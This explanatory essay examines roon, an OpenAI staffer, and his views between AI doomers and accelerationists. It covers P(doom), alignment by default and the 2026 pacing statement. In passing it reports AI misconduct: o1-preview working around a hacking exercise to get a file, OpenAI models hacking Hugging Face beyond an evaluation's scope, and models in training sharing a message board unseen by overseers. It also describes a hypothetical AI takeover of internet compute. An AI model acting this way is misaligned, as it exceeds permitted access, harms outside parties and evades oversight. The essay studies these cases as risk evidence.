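# roon's position between AI doomers and effective accelerationists

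## Who roon is and what the two camps believe

roon is the pseudonym of a widely read writer on X, formerly Twitter, who posts under the handle @tszzl. Readers know roon as a member of the technical staff at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and as a voice in the public argument over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Two loose camps have set the terms of that argument online. "Doomers" think that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or some comparable, permanent loss. Effective accelerationists, who shorten their name to "e/acc" and pronounce it "ee-ack", want the world to develop technology, and AI above all, as fast as possible. roon has quarrelled with both. He regards the danger as real and most worry about it as useless, and he has helped build the technology while rejecting e/acc.

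### The account and its author

The longest single statement of roon's views is a late 2024 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the show Doom Debates. Nathan Labenz rebroadcast it on The Cognitive Revolution as *roon's Heroic Duty*. Labenz introduced roon as an influential anonymous account run by a member of OpenAI's technical staff, and said that roon does not speak for the company. roon said that people expose his identity about five times a year, but that he still prefers to reveal little.

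In late 2021, roon first became known for popularising two slang terms unrelated to AI risk. A "shape rotator" is good at mathematical and spatial reasoning, such as mentally rotating a solid figure on a test, while a "wordcel" is good with words, bad at practical problems and resentful about being poorly rewarded. Shapira credits roon with inventing both terms, but Know Your Meme's *Wordcel / Shape Rotator / Mathcel* traces "wordcel" to a 4chan thread of June 2019 and leaves open whether roon had seen it. By February 2022 the investor Marc Andreessen was using the words, and roon published an essay, "A Song of Shapes and Words", to explain them. In it he said he had no real opinion on the IQ debate behind the joke and admitted that he would "weaponize any emotionally charged discourse for satire and engagement". His later posts on extinction may therefore also be partly satire or attempts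 to get engagement.

When Shapira asked about his "quest", roon said it was to document the era, meaning the San Francisco AI industry and the scale of its ambition. He thought nobody had been describing these in the right language. His models are Michael Lewis and Antonio García Martínez, who wrote *Chaos Monkeys*. Both wrote about industries they had worked in. Xiao's *Action-driven Intelligence* recommends roon's blog, which has the tagline "gonzo journalism in the age of AGI". "Gonzo" is accurate because roon is part of the industry he documents. The 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol drew him in. AlphaGo played a move in it that some commentators took for a mistake. He told Shapira that he wants to see "works of excellence" and finds the usual promise of higher GDP true but boring.

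### Doomers

"Doomer" is often an insult, though some people accept it; Shapira speaks of "my type of doomers". Studio Dirt lists it among rival labels that include "decels", for people who want to decelerate technology, and "safetycels", for people who put safety first. The word covers very different degrees of alarm, which people in the field compare by asking for a P(doom), a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

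Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is at the far end. He holds that extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's. Shapira's own estimate is roughly 50%. People who work in the industry can also give high estimates. Jan Leike, while still at OpenAI, gave a range of 10 to 90%, which Shapira cited to roon for comparison.

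Such numbers mean little without a definition of doom. Shapira defined it for roon as a future in which most of the value now in human life is gone, leaving a tiny fraction, none, or negative value. By that definition, a lasting dictatorship that ruled through AI would count only if life under it had lost most of its value. Other writers include any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so they would count such a dictatorship. Two people with the same expectations about the next fifty years can therefore report quite different P(doom)s.

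Most doomers share an argument about alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably act on the goals and values their developers intend. They believe that a system far more capable than people, with goals slightly different from the intended ones, would gather resources to pursue its own goals, and nobody could stop it. The worry developed among the rationalists, an internet community devoted to reasoning clearly and removing cognitive bias, and among effective altruists, who try to calculate how to do the most good. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that both groups kept AI safety going as a small research field for years before ChatGPT made it a public controversy.

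In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than a thousand people signed at the outset, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The group PauseAI campaigns to halt frontier development altogether. A Center for AI Safety statement in May 2023 said only that the risk of extinction deserved priority. By then, some people who believed in the risk did not support a pause. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed the May statement while continuing to build AI systems.

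### Effective accelerationism

The rival movement, effective accelerationism, started half as a joke. A Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022 as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and later conceded that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". Its name is a jab at effective altruism. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the transcript of a live discussion, Jezos recalls that effective altruism was popular and "we decided to troll them a bit". In the same conversation, the founders complain that their opponents would wreck the "techno-capital machine", meaning technology and markets driving each other forward, and give control to "a few hall monitors".

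In December 2023, Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon. Fortune (2023) describes Verdon as a former quantum computing engineer at Google and says the movement believes the only ethical course is to advance technology almost regardless of the consequences.

Beff Jezos's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022) starts from an idea in thermodynamics, which *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* places at the movement's core and calls "somewhat memetically sticky". The physicist Jeremy England proposed that matter with energy flowing through it tends to settle into forms that are good at absorbing and dissipating that energy. His proposal builds on a result in statistical physics: the likelihood of a process exactly reversing falls exponentially with the entropy it produces. Jezos infers that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more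 usable energy. In his account, life copies itself because more copies consume more energy, and intelligence speeds this up by spotting patterns that lead to resources. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for those resources, and capitalism is itself a form of intelligence because it moves resources toward whichever of them prove useful. Accelerating all this, he argues, follows the "will of the universe" toward a "technocapital singularity".

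For the step from physics to markets Jezos relies on Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which he states as a rule that average fitness changes in proportion to the variance in fitness. A simple version takes two lines. Let each type i make up a share p_i of a population and grow at a fixed rate f_i, and let F be the average growth rate. Each share then changes at the rate p_i(f_i − F), so that

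dF/dt = Σ p_i f_i (f_i − F) = Var(f).

If half of an economy consists of firms growing at 2% a year and the other half of firms growing at 6%, average growth at first rises by 0.04 percentage points a year, because the faster firms become a larger share of the economy. If every firm grows at 4%, the average stays the same. Jezos objects to regulation because he thinks it suppresses variance and so stops the improvement.

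The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion does not follow from it. "Fitness" here means only a rate of growth or copying, so a fraud that grows at 6% is fitter than an honest business that grows at 2%. Similarly, the thermodynamics describes which changes are hard to undo, which does not give us a way to rank civilisations, and the fact that nature tends towards something is no reason to promote it. One reader replied to Jezos's notes with the story of a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil.

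Few people can have adopted the e/acc label for the physics. Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, were among the technology figures who took an interest in the movement. In The New Atlantis' reading, it offered them relief from a decade of public hostility to their industry. By September 2023 there were so many variants that a poster quoted by Studio Dirt joked about testing a suspected Beff Jezos by asking for ten e/acc forks. Molly White, a critic of both sides, argued in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that effective altruism and e/acc both put a thin philosophical veneer over Silicon Valley's old impulses. That may be a fair comment on motives, but it doesn't settle the disagreement about AI.

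### Four questions

The disagreement is about four questions: how likely catastrophe is, whether anyone can steer development, whether it should be slowed, and whether it matters if humans or their successors inherit the future. People often assume that an answer to one settles the rest, which causes much of the confusion about roon.

Doomers put the likelihood of AI catastrophe somewhere between "substantial" and "almost certain". The e/acc founders rarely give a figure. Jezos dismisses the fear that AI will fill the world with "zombie" intelligences that feel nothing, because he thinks conscious minds would outcompete them. He offers no evidence for this large empirical claim in his notes beyond a general appeal to thermodynamics and evolution. The founders don't claim that nothing can go wrong. Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, has called alignment work valuable "reliability engineering"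 and complained about people who say e/acc opposes it.

Doomers doubt that engineers can steer a superhuman machine, but they must believe that governments and companies can steer the AI industry, or a campaign for a pause would be pointless. Jezos denies that governments and companies can do this. He argues that an economy is too complex and too poorly observed for any authority to control, that regulators work from crude models of it, and that a central controller who becomes corrupt brings down the whole system. This conflicts somewhat with his call to speed up the industry's development, since people who can speed it up can presumably slow it down.

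Shapira grants that whether to slow down depends heavily on the first question. He called a pause a bad plan that he hates to recommend and that only desperation justifies, and he told roon that with a P(doom) of 1% he would press ahead too. E/acc has no such threshold. Jezos has said, "Acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death."

The camps' deepest disagreement is about humanity's successors, because it could persist even if they agreed on every prediction. Jezos writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and he expects later generations to see attachment to the human form much as we see the belief that the sun circles the earth. On this view, a future of thriving machine minds without people could be a success. Most doomers would call it the catastrophe they warn of. They fear successors who care about nothing that people care about, though few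 object to minds made of silicon as such, and many would welcome descendants who had changed beyond recognition. Many people who call themselves e/acc also want humans to survive, and expect that they will.

### What roon calls himself

Shapira asked roon whether he belonged to any movement, such as the effective altruists or accelerationists. "Not super," roon replied. He said he had once called himself a neoliberal on Twitter, meaning free-market and centre-left, and had perhaps once thought of himself as an effective altruist. When he joined Twitter, he became one of the "post-rationalists", who shared the rationalists' interests but doubted that any formula leads reliably to truth, and who often pointed to scientific findings that nobody could reproduce. He found this funny in retrospect because he had never called himself a rationalist, though he decided he had maybe been one "in everything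 but name". He sees no benefit in having a label now.

In college, roon said, his politics changed several times, but he always judged views by which would lead to faster and better technological progress. An accelerationist could say the same, but the circles roon describes as his own are where the fear of AI took shape. That mixture explains much of why each camp has at times taken him for an ally.

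### Reading the record

Most of roon's statements about AI are short posts. Many are ironic, some have since been deleted, and a number survive mainly because someone else quoted them. Readers who see a post only as a quotation may miss the joke it was replying to. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI at length, wrote *Read the Roon* in 2024 largely to preserve one exchange of such posts. Mowshowitz admires roon but disagrees with him, and describes the arguments as "some good, some bad and many absurd".

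The Shapira interview is better evidence, because a sceptical questioner kept asking what roon meant. But the published transcript contains errors such as "pee doom" for P(doom) and "word cell" for "wordcel", so it may also be wrong about small words such as "not" that can change a sentence's meaning. roon also hedged often. He said that he did not fully endorse an earlier thread on duty, that he had been "partly being theatric" in it, that he was young and his philosophy could still change, and that within a week he would regret any P(doom) he gave. At one point he stopped to work out which facts about OpenAI's models were already public.

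## What roon accepts and rejects in the case for AI risk

In 2024, roon posted that being afraid of existential risk from AI progress is "prudent and advisable". A Doom Debates listener then suggested him as a guest, which led to his interview with Liron Shapira. Zvi Mowshowitz had already called roon "the better critic we need" in *AI #27*, a 2023 issue of his newsletter, in its regular section on people who worry about AI killing everyone.

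Shapira asked whether roon would sign the May 2023 statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. "Oh, obviously," roon said, adding that it was "not a very high bar". He thought it logically incoherent to believe that AI will change everything, and perhaps run the world, but that building it poses no existential risk. That argument shows only that the risk is above zero.

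He also accepted many of the claims doomers base on it. He said AGI was very near and that he would be more surprised if AI companies failed to build superintelligence in the next decade or two than if they succeeded. He accepted some version of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with quite different goals will all seek resources and access because these help achieve almost any goal. His example was OpenAI's o1-preview, which obtained a file in a hacking exercise by setting up a new software environment with a command to print it. He said developers feel "almost proud" of such tricks but also wish the model wouldn't do them, and he compared this to having a child.

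### Below 1%

roon said he had "studiously tried to not have" a P(doom), so Shapira narrowed it down for him. Was it near Jan Leike's 10 to 90%? roon put himself "definitely below 10%". Was it above 1%? That depended on the day, he said, but the probability of total value destruction was likely under 1% and certainly not zero.

Shapira had defined doom narrowly, and near the end of the interview roon explained that his number left out outcomes he considers bad but not total. These included a military dictatorship that runs on AI and "value lock-in", in which a particular group of AIs and their values dominates for a very long time. He gave no figure for either. Elsewhere in the interview he said that agreed monitoring could "shave some percents off" the doom scenarios. He was probably referring to the wider class of disasters, since his estimate for total doom was already below one percent.

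Even a 1% chance of everyone dying amounts to 80 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, before counting anyone not yet born. Introducing the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz asked what P(doom) the laboratories expect the rest of humanity to accept. He thought the evidence for roon's low number was much weaker than the evidence for roon's views on how powerful AI will become.

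### What surviving the Cold War proves

Shapira also made a more general argument, which he credited to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It compares inventing technologies to pulling them out of a bag. Most have helped, but one day humanity may pull out something powerful and harmful that it cannot put back. roon was "instinctually skeptical". He said that governments and individual officers had repeatedly decided against nuclear war, and that people who attribute survival to luck give humanity no credit for those decisions.

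Shapira replied by citing Vasili Arkhipov, who refused to agree to a nuclear launch from a Soviet submarine in 1962, and Stanislav Petrov, who judged a Soviet missile warning to be false in 1983. roon agreed that these cases were alarming, but asked whether they were really near misses if there had been 10 to 20 of them and no war.

If 20 incidents had each carried a 50% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would be about one in a million, so roon is right that they cannot all have been coin flips. If each had carried a 5% chance, the chance of avoiding war would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. Survival would then not be very surprising, though war would still have been more likely. Shapira made the same point with the example of a poker player who wins the pot but knows he should have folded. He guessed that the risk was 1 to 2% a year, which he said gives roughly even odds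 over 70 years. That is correct for 1%, but at 2% the chance of survival falls to about 24%.

Survival is still some evidence for roon's side. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that the world is robust, with a 0.1% risk of nuclear war each year, or fragile, with a 1% risk. Seventy years of peace have a probability of 93% in the robust world and 49% in the fragile one, so that person should now think the robust world about 65% likely. That is a real shift, but far too small to justify confidence. Some people would reject even this shift, because nobody is left to make the calculation in worlds that ended. That objection is weaker for nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors, and Shapira did not base his case on it. roon said he needed to think more before he had an intelligent answer, and conceded that "we certainly played the wrong hand many times".

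He has since moved toward the gloomier reading. In a 2026 post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, roon wrote that he was sympathetic to anthropic arguments, which reason from the fact that one exists at a particular time and place. He wrote that a planet goes through a machine intelligence singularity only once, and that it is "pretty weird" to be alive for it, which "bodes poorly in some ways". In a common argument of this kind, being alive at the singularity suggests that humanity's future may be short, because if that future were vast, most people who ever live would be born after the singularity. Philosophers dispute this reasoning, and roon gave no numerical estimate.

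### Why he expects to avoid the worst

Labenz traced roon's optimism to three beliefs: models trained on human writing are largely aligned by default, competing AI systems will moderate one another, and the "good guys" will build powerful AI first.

The argument for alignment by default starts from how developers train a language model. The model first learns to predict text, and to do that well it must imitate the people who wrote it. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that human raters prefer. roon argues that this second stage draws out a character the model has already absorbed. He pointed to Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The company had promised an alternative to "woke" AI, yet Grok still sounded liberal to many users. roon argued that authoritative prose on the internet mostly comes from people with that outlook,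 so a model that writes in the style picks up the views. Grok is good evidence that human writing leaves a lasting mark on a model, but poor evidence for alignment, because xAI didn't get the character it wanted.

Labenz granted that models had learned human values far better than he expected. But he had tested an early GPT-4 without its safety training and found it "shockingly amoral", so he doubted that good behaviour comes by default.

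Shapira's objection was more fundamental. He expected training to select for whatever scores well on tests, and a capable enough system to drop its pleasant character whenever cheating scored better. roon called this fair and said developers should monitor for it, but he pointed to recent tests of o1. The testers had told the model to reach its goal by any means and had built a situation that invited bad behaviour, yet it misbehaved only about 1% of the time. He compared this to asking how likely Shapira was to "break bad" in a given year. The comparison understates the risk, because Shapira is one person and a popular model runs millions of times a day. At a rate of 1%, even a million comparable situations would produce 10,000 bad acts.

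They also disagreed about what happens when a model leaves training and starts running companies. roon answered that chatbots already meet many situations unlike their training and usually extrapolate benevolently. When Shapira noted that people can gang up on a dangerous person but perhaps not on a superintelligence, roon agreed that an AI would need to be "far more aligned than any human". He also called it obvious that enough optimisation pressure on a task, without guardrails, would probably misalign a model. He claimed only that the methods that work on very intelligent models will probably be a continuation of today's, and he thought laboratories should assume that today's methods will break.

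The events of July 2026 count against the more comfortable version of this view. In 2024, roon had said that people must "try very hard" to manipulate models into behaving badly. But during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation involved hacking, but attacking an outside company was not part of the test. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI discovered only afterwards that models in training had for months had access to what amounted to a shared message board.

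The message board also raises doubts about roon's hope that competing AIs will keep one another in check. Shapira had argued that businesses competing for profit would erode whatever restraint their AIs had. "Probably," roon said, but he compared the result to quantitative trading, where firms will do almost anything for money and rivals exploit their mistakes. He would not guarantee that it would all balance out. Trading firms operate under an exchange and a government that none of them can overpower, and superintelligences might have no such authority over them. Rivals can also cooperate against everyone else. The OpenAI agents all belonged to one company, so the case is little evidence of how competing companies' systems would treat each other, but it gives no support to the idea that AIs will naturally police one another.

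Shapira then described a few AIs that pull ahead of the rest, find unknown security flaws and quietly take over computing power across the internet. roon found this plausible and asked who would reach that level first. He suggested that if someone will reach it anyway, perhaps well-meaning developers should race to do so, so that their systems can patch the flaws before terrorists exploit them. He admitted that the "good guys" argument "sounds kind of stupid or cliche", but still considered this the important goal.

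Labenz distrusts any analysis that starts by sorting people into good guys and bad guys, because history and psychology experiments suggest that people stop questioning that assumption when it most needs questioning. He worried about a "main character mindset" among talented young researchers. roon does have some relevant experience. In a 2024 exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz preserved, he said that he had gone to OpenAI's leadership when planned releases worried him, and that each time his worry had proved mistaken. But a few harmless releases are weak evidence about far more capable systems, just as years without a nuclear war were weak evidence about the risk of one.

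roon's hope for competition is also in tension with his hope for a good winner, because competitors can restrain one another only if they are roughly equal, while the good guys can secure the world's software only if they have a clear lead. A large enough lead would also bring the value lock-in that roon fears. Perhaps a narrow lead would be enough to patch the flaws without giving anyone control, but he did not argue for this. He described the plan as "balancing several razor wires" and said it needs great skill at every step. Shapira pointed out that roon was still giving it a 99% chance of success. If the plan had ten steps and failing any of them meant total doom, each would have to succeed 99.9% of the time. roon's answer was that many failures would be bad without destroying all human value.

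Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at roon's employer, OpenAI, has since qualified the argument. He wrote in September 2026 that the need for defences against other AI was the strongest reason he saw to keep training smarter models quickly. But he warned against letting it become "an excuse for recklessness", and called racing ahead at all costs absurd given the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Open models, rules and a pause

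Shapira said that even if the leading laboratories do everything right, someone could take a freely downloadable model and point it at any goal "like a missile". roon thought this entirely possible. He expected Meta, then the best-known publisher of such models, to stop once they became valuable enough, and said that beyond some level of capability immediate release to the whole world "feels pretty irresponsible". When Shapira asked whether his optimism depended on Meta stopping, roon said no, because turning an open model into, say, a designer of bioweapons would still take a lot of computing power. But computing gets cheaper every year, so this reassurance weakens with time. Other publishers matter too. By August 2026 the policy writer Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, was saying that defenders had little time to prepare for open versions of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable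 models.

roon's support for regulation was real but limited. He wanted an international framework for coordination, shared monitoring, public testing of what models can do, and perhaps advance agreements never to build certain weapons with AI. A pause was another matter. He thought it was neither a good idea nor possible, even if PauseAI controlled every company in the San Francisco Bay Area, because the process was already in motion. This is one form of his wider claim that AGI is inevitable. Shapira saw a possible contradiction in asking for international rules while calling an international pause hopeless. roon replied that transparency demands much less of governments, and that no international law is strong enough to stop AI development worldwide. He made one exception: a "massively bad event" might make a pause politically thinkable.

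That reply removes the contradiction. It also means his case against pausing in 2024 rested partly on a political forecast, which could change even if his P(doom) did not.

### "Capabilities vs alignment"

People in AI safety often divide research into alignment work and capabilities work, which lets systems do more. roon rejects this division. He posted in early 2024 that people "become mind killed" once they accept it, using rationalist slang for letting loyalty to a side replace thinking.

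Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows why he might say so. Alignment researchers helped develop it to make models follow human wishes. It also turned raw text predictors into products that millions of people would use, so it would have been a mistake to classify it as only safety work or only capabilities work.

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that most alignment work probably also improves capabilities, and that much capabilities work can help with alignment. But he asked roon what framing would be better, and suggested asking whether advancing a particular piece of work makes good outcomes more likely. A project can contribute to both alignment and capabilities and still speed up our ability to control AI more than it speeds up AI itself, or the reverse.

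Mowshowitz has the stronger argument here, because someone has to decide how many researchers work on each kind of project. In 2026, Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation estimated that about 20 of more than 1,000 OpenAI researchers were working on alignment and control for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Mowshowitz quotes him urging the company to move most of its researchers to such projects. Both the estimate and the advice are open to dispute, but both require some version of the distinction that roon dislikes.

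### From "spice must flow" to pacing

roon's profile on X once declared that the spice must flow. The phrase comes from the *Dune* stories, in which an empire depends on an unbroken supply of a drug, and Zvi Mowshowitz took it to mean that we should just go ahead. By October 2026 the profile read "we must pace the frontier".

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of the leading AI companies, appeared in between, on 28 July. They warn that their companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools to slow down together do not yet exist. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

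roon signed. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 signatures, among them "Roon — Member of Technical Staff, OpenAI". The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison. roon joked that he had signed with his real name but the organisers "decided it's cooler if I'm roon", in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI endorsed the statement, so signing took no great courage, but it was not automatic either. By one rough count in the same article, about 3% of OpenAI's staff had signed by that evening, compared with about 10% at Anthropic.

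Stan (2026) stresses in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories are not asking anyone to slow down now. A pause would stop frontier development, while pacing means having a way to slow it and agreeing on when to do so. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety and compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes. Eth compares pacing to not bolting on a rocket engine that takes the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until someone can turn the rocket off. Dean Ball, who signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called "pace" a weasel word and would have preferred the signatories to ask for the option to stop. Mowshowitz thought "pace" was a good word because many of them would not have signed if the word had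 been "stop".

We can therefore infer little about roon's P(doom) from his signature. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he sees "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed without believing that the current pace is dangerous yet. Someone who puts total doom below 1% could agree with Hadfield. The request also fits what roon told Shapira in 2024, when he wanted international coordination and doubted that anyone had the means to halt development. He treated the lack of means as a reason to dismiss a pause then, but in 2026 he asked the government to help build them. The Hugging Face attack had become public about a week before the statement and resembles the bad event he had described, though we can't tell from the timing alone why he signed.

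The new profile line is weaker evidence than the signature, because roon jokes constantly and his company had moved in the same direction. In early September, Pachocki called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown by AI companies (Fortune, 2026). A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay whose title, "We must pace the frontier", roon's line repeats exactly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei in almost the same words, as Reece (2026) notes in *Pacing the frontier*.

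Slower development may also benefit the leading companies. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that their calls for pacing may be sincere, but argues that they would gain useful time to work through the "overhangs" that rapid model progress has created. In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon learn how difficult it is to get every frontier developer to accept one. roon had made much the same objection to PauseAI two years earlier.

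## The dispute over inevitability, worry and duty

In late February 2024, months before he told Shapira that a pause was impossible, roon went further on X. He wrote that "pretty much nothing needs to change course" for AGI to arrive, and that worrying about timelines was "idle anxiety, outside your control". He said readers should instead be anxious about "stupid mortal things", such as whether their parents hated them or their wives loved them. He thought this should be even more clarifying coming from someone at OpenAI, because if he felt no control, nobody else should. He wrote that AGI would still happen if he, half his colleagues and Sam Altman dropped dead.

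When Zvi Mowshowitz first reproduced the post, he left out the word "half", and a reader objected that this changed the meaning. The misquoted version said AGI would arrive even without anyone at OpenAI, which implies that a rival could build it. With "half" restored, roon may have meant that OpenAI was so close to AGI that the remaining half of its staff would finish building it. A board or a government could in principle stop one company that was close to AGI, but stopping a whole field of rivals takes rules that bind all of them.

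PauseAI replied that AGI is not inevitable, because it takes "hordes of engineers with million dollar paychecks", a working supply chain for extremely complex hardware, and a public that lets the companies gamble. A poster called Simeon estimated that fewer than 200 people were irreplaceable and that OpenAI was more than a year ahead. He argued that any one of those people could change the timing and would have "blood on their hands" if haste ended in disaster. Tolga Bilge accepted roon's premise but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that governments had to step in because a less responsible company would take OpenAI's place if it paused. Connor Leahy, who started the AI safety company Conjecture, thanked roon for having the nerve to say it and urged everyone else to stop feeling sorry for themselves and act.

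roon made fun of them. He complained of "emojis harassing me today", meaning accounts that display the pause-button symbol to support a halt. He had only advised people to be anxious about things they could control, he said, "and they're like shame on you". He also defended deleting posts. He did it when people were likely to misread them, never to protect secrets, and he called anyone who kept screenshots a "de facto antisocial idiot". Then he restated his view more grandly. It was fine to watch "the dance of the gods, the clash of titans", but not to fret about who would win, and political culture was wrong to treat general anxiety as a civic duty. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that there is only one God, who finds nothing funnier than letting ordinary mortals gum up the plans of false ones. He cited *The Lord of the Rings*, where hobbits bring down a dark lord.

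### Whether anyone has control

roon had run three claims together: that most people cannot affect the outcome, that nobody can, and that anxiety is a bad motive even for people who can. Mowshowitz agreed that idle worry does no good to someone who isn't trying to gain some control, "as most people on Earth are not and should not be". He objected when roon extended this to everyone.

Most people have almost no influence, but even that can matter when the stakes are this high. Suppose one person's campaigning lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that saves eight lives in expectation. Nobody can measure so small an effect, and a clumsy campaign might raise the risk, so the calculation doesn't oblige everyone to campaign. It is no reason to lie awake either, but it does mean that being one person among billions isn't a sufficient reason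 to do nothing, just as it isn't a sufficient reason not to vote.

roon's case that nobody has control began with himself, and that is a weak place to start. A technical employee's sense of powerlessness tells us little about what a president, a regulator or a chip manufacturer could do. His thought experiment about sudden deaths has a similar gap, because it tests only whether AGI depends on one group of people. Imagine five companies, each with an independent 50% chance of building AGI within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. Remove one company and it is still about 94%, so employees at each of them could truthfully say that their own departure would change very little. But if an agreement reduced every company's chance to 10%, the total would fall to about 41%. This is the situation Bilge described, and it makes roon's observation an argument for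 regulation.

Even if AGI is certain to arrive, people may still affect when it arrives and how safe it is. One reader who thought roon "basically right" expected that if OpenAI lost its lead, someone else, quite likely worse, would win months or a few years later. He conceded that the delay might make the difference between a good future and a bad one, though he wouldn't bet on it. Someone who thinks alignment research is making progress but needs time has more reason to bet on it. roon's hope that well-meaning developers will build AGI first also assumes that people can influence who does.

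By 2026 people with much more authority than roon were acting as if they had some control. In *Pacing consensus*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting voluntary slowdowns to "become commonplace" until the industry has shared safety standards. In an August article on pacing, Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI was deliberately slowing development. Jack Clark notes that the July statement roon signed was also signed by chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But these people had to ask for help, which supports a narrower version of roon's claim, that no single company could set the pace for the others.

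Whether one company can usefully stop by itself depends on how great the danger is. Hammond said the companies felt locked into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing whatever its rivals do, although all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, disagreed. He thought the situation had become dangerous enough for a company to stop alone, and that one stopping would make it easier for others to follow. If a company values staying in the race at 1 and avoiding catastrophe at 100, it should continue only while its own work adds less than one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. Above that, it does better to stop, even without an agreement. Mowshowitz did not yet think the danger was as high as Irving did, but said he was much less confident in his own view than he had been two weeks before.

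### What roon kept when Leahy pressed him

In his first long reply in 2024, Leahy responded to the line about gods by writing that they have power only because they trick people into doing their bidding, and that submitting to them is easier than admitting that we have agency. He described San Francisco as a city that looks heroic and libertarian but rewards conformity and sells people freedom from worry. He gave an example, which he told readers to treat as fictional, of AI researchers who became depressed about their company's work. They drove into the desert, took a lot of acid, and came back feeling better without confronting their chief executive. Leahy said that roon was by all accounts a good guy, but that "spiritual shambling corpses like him" could at least serve as "a grim warning".

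roon called this "super well written" and said that Leahy had somewhat mistaken him. Leahy was "obviously not powerless", and neither were his students, and they should do what they could for their cause. roon also said he was not e/acc. This abandoned the claim that nobody has control, though he presented it as a clarification. The original post had plainly told everyone else to feel no more control than he did.

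He kept the claim about most people but gave a different reason for it. He wrote that the majority have no insight into whether AGI will cause ruin, whether a gamma-ray burst will end mankind, or whether electing the wrong candidate will doom the earth to global warming. These comparisons don't support his argument. Nobody can do anything about a gamma-ray burst, but voters decide elections, usually without expert knowledge of the climate. If AI policy is more like the election than the burst, people's ignorance is a reason to inform them.

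He also stood by his claim about anxiety, arguing that even an alignment researcher works best by thinking about these problems and playing with them, without "neuroticism as the motivating force". His own habits fit this advice. He told Shapira on The Cognitive Revolution that one of his favourite tests of a new model was to ask it for a Miltonic epic about misalignment, to see whether it could move him.

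Some of his critics accepted part of this. Leahy wrote that people usually respond to a threat badly, by spiralling, becoming depressed or joining whichever faction hates the threat most, and that doing nothing is often better. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's article suggested that the habit persists because anxiety about the latest political event signals that one's reactions matter to the fate of the world, and calling it a civic duty makes the signal respectable. But Leahy objected to judging beliefs by how they make people feel. He wanted the world to be good, which he considered separate from feeling good about it.

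roon replied on 7 March that he sympathised, but that anxiety makes the world worse in itself and also makes people less capable. Worry once led farmers to make sure that the harvest would last the winter. Now it cripples people over promotions or talking to girls. The farming example supports a more limited conclusion than his original advice, because that worry was useful when it led someone to check the harvest. A person can be too anxious about AI, or anxious without doing anything, and still be right to have noticed a danger.

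roon's own worries about planned releases followed the same pattern. He told Leahy that each time he took one to OpenAI's leaders, he had been "wrong to worry". Mowshowitz took this to mean that things had turned out fine, and pointed out that most concerns worth raising ought to turn out fine. A smoke alarm that sounds only when the house is certainly on fire is a bad alarm. roon's worry had prompted him to ask people who could do something, which is what his critics wanted from him.

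roon also used his influence after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then took him back. He reminded people that alignment research was vital and that they should not throw the baby out with the bathwater. Mowshowitz was glad he did, but alarmed that anybody needed the reminder.

### Duty

roon summed up his spirituality as "find your duty and do it without fretting about the outcome". He said he had found his own and had been doing it long before the market rewarded him. The idea is central to the Bhagavad Gita, the Hindu scripture in which the warrior Arjuna sees his relatives and teachers in the opposing army and doesn't want to fight. The god Krishna, who is driving his chariot, tells him to do his duty as a warrior without attachment to the results.

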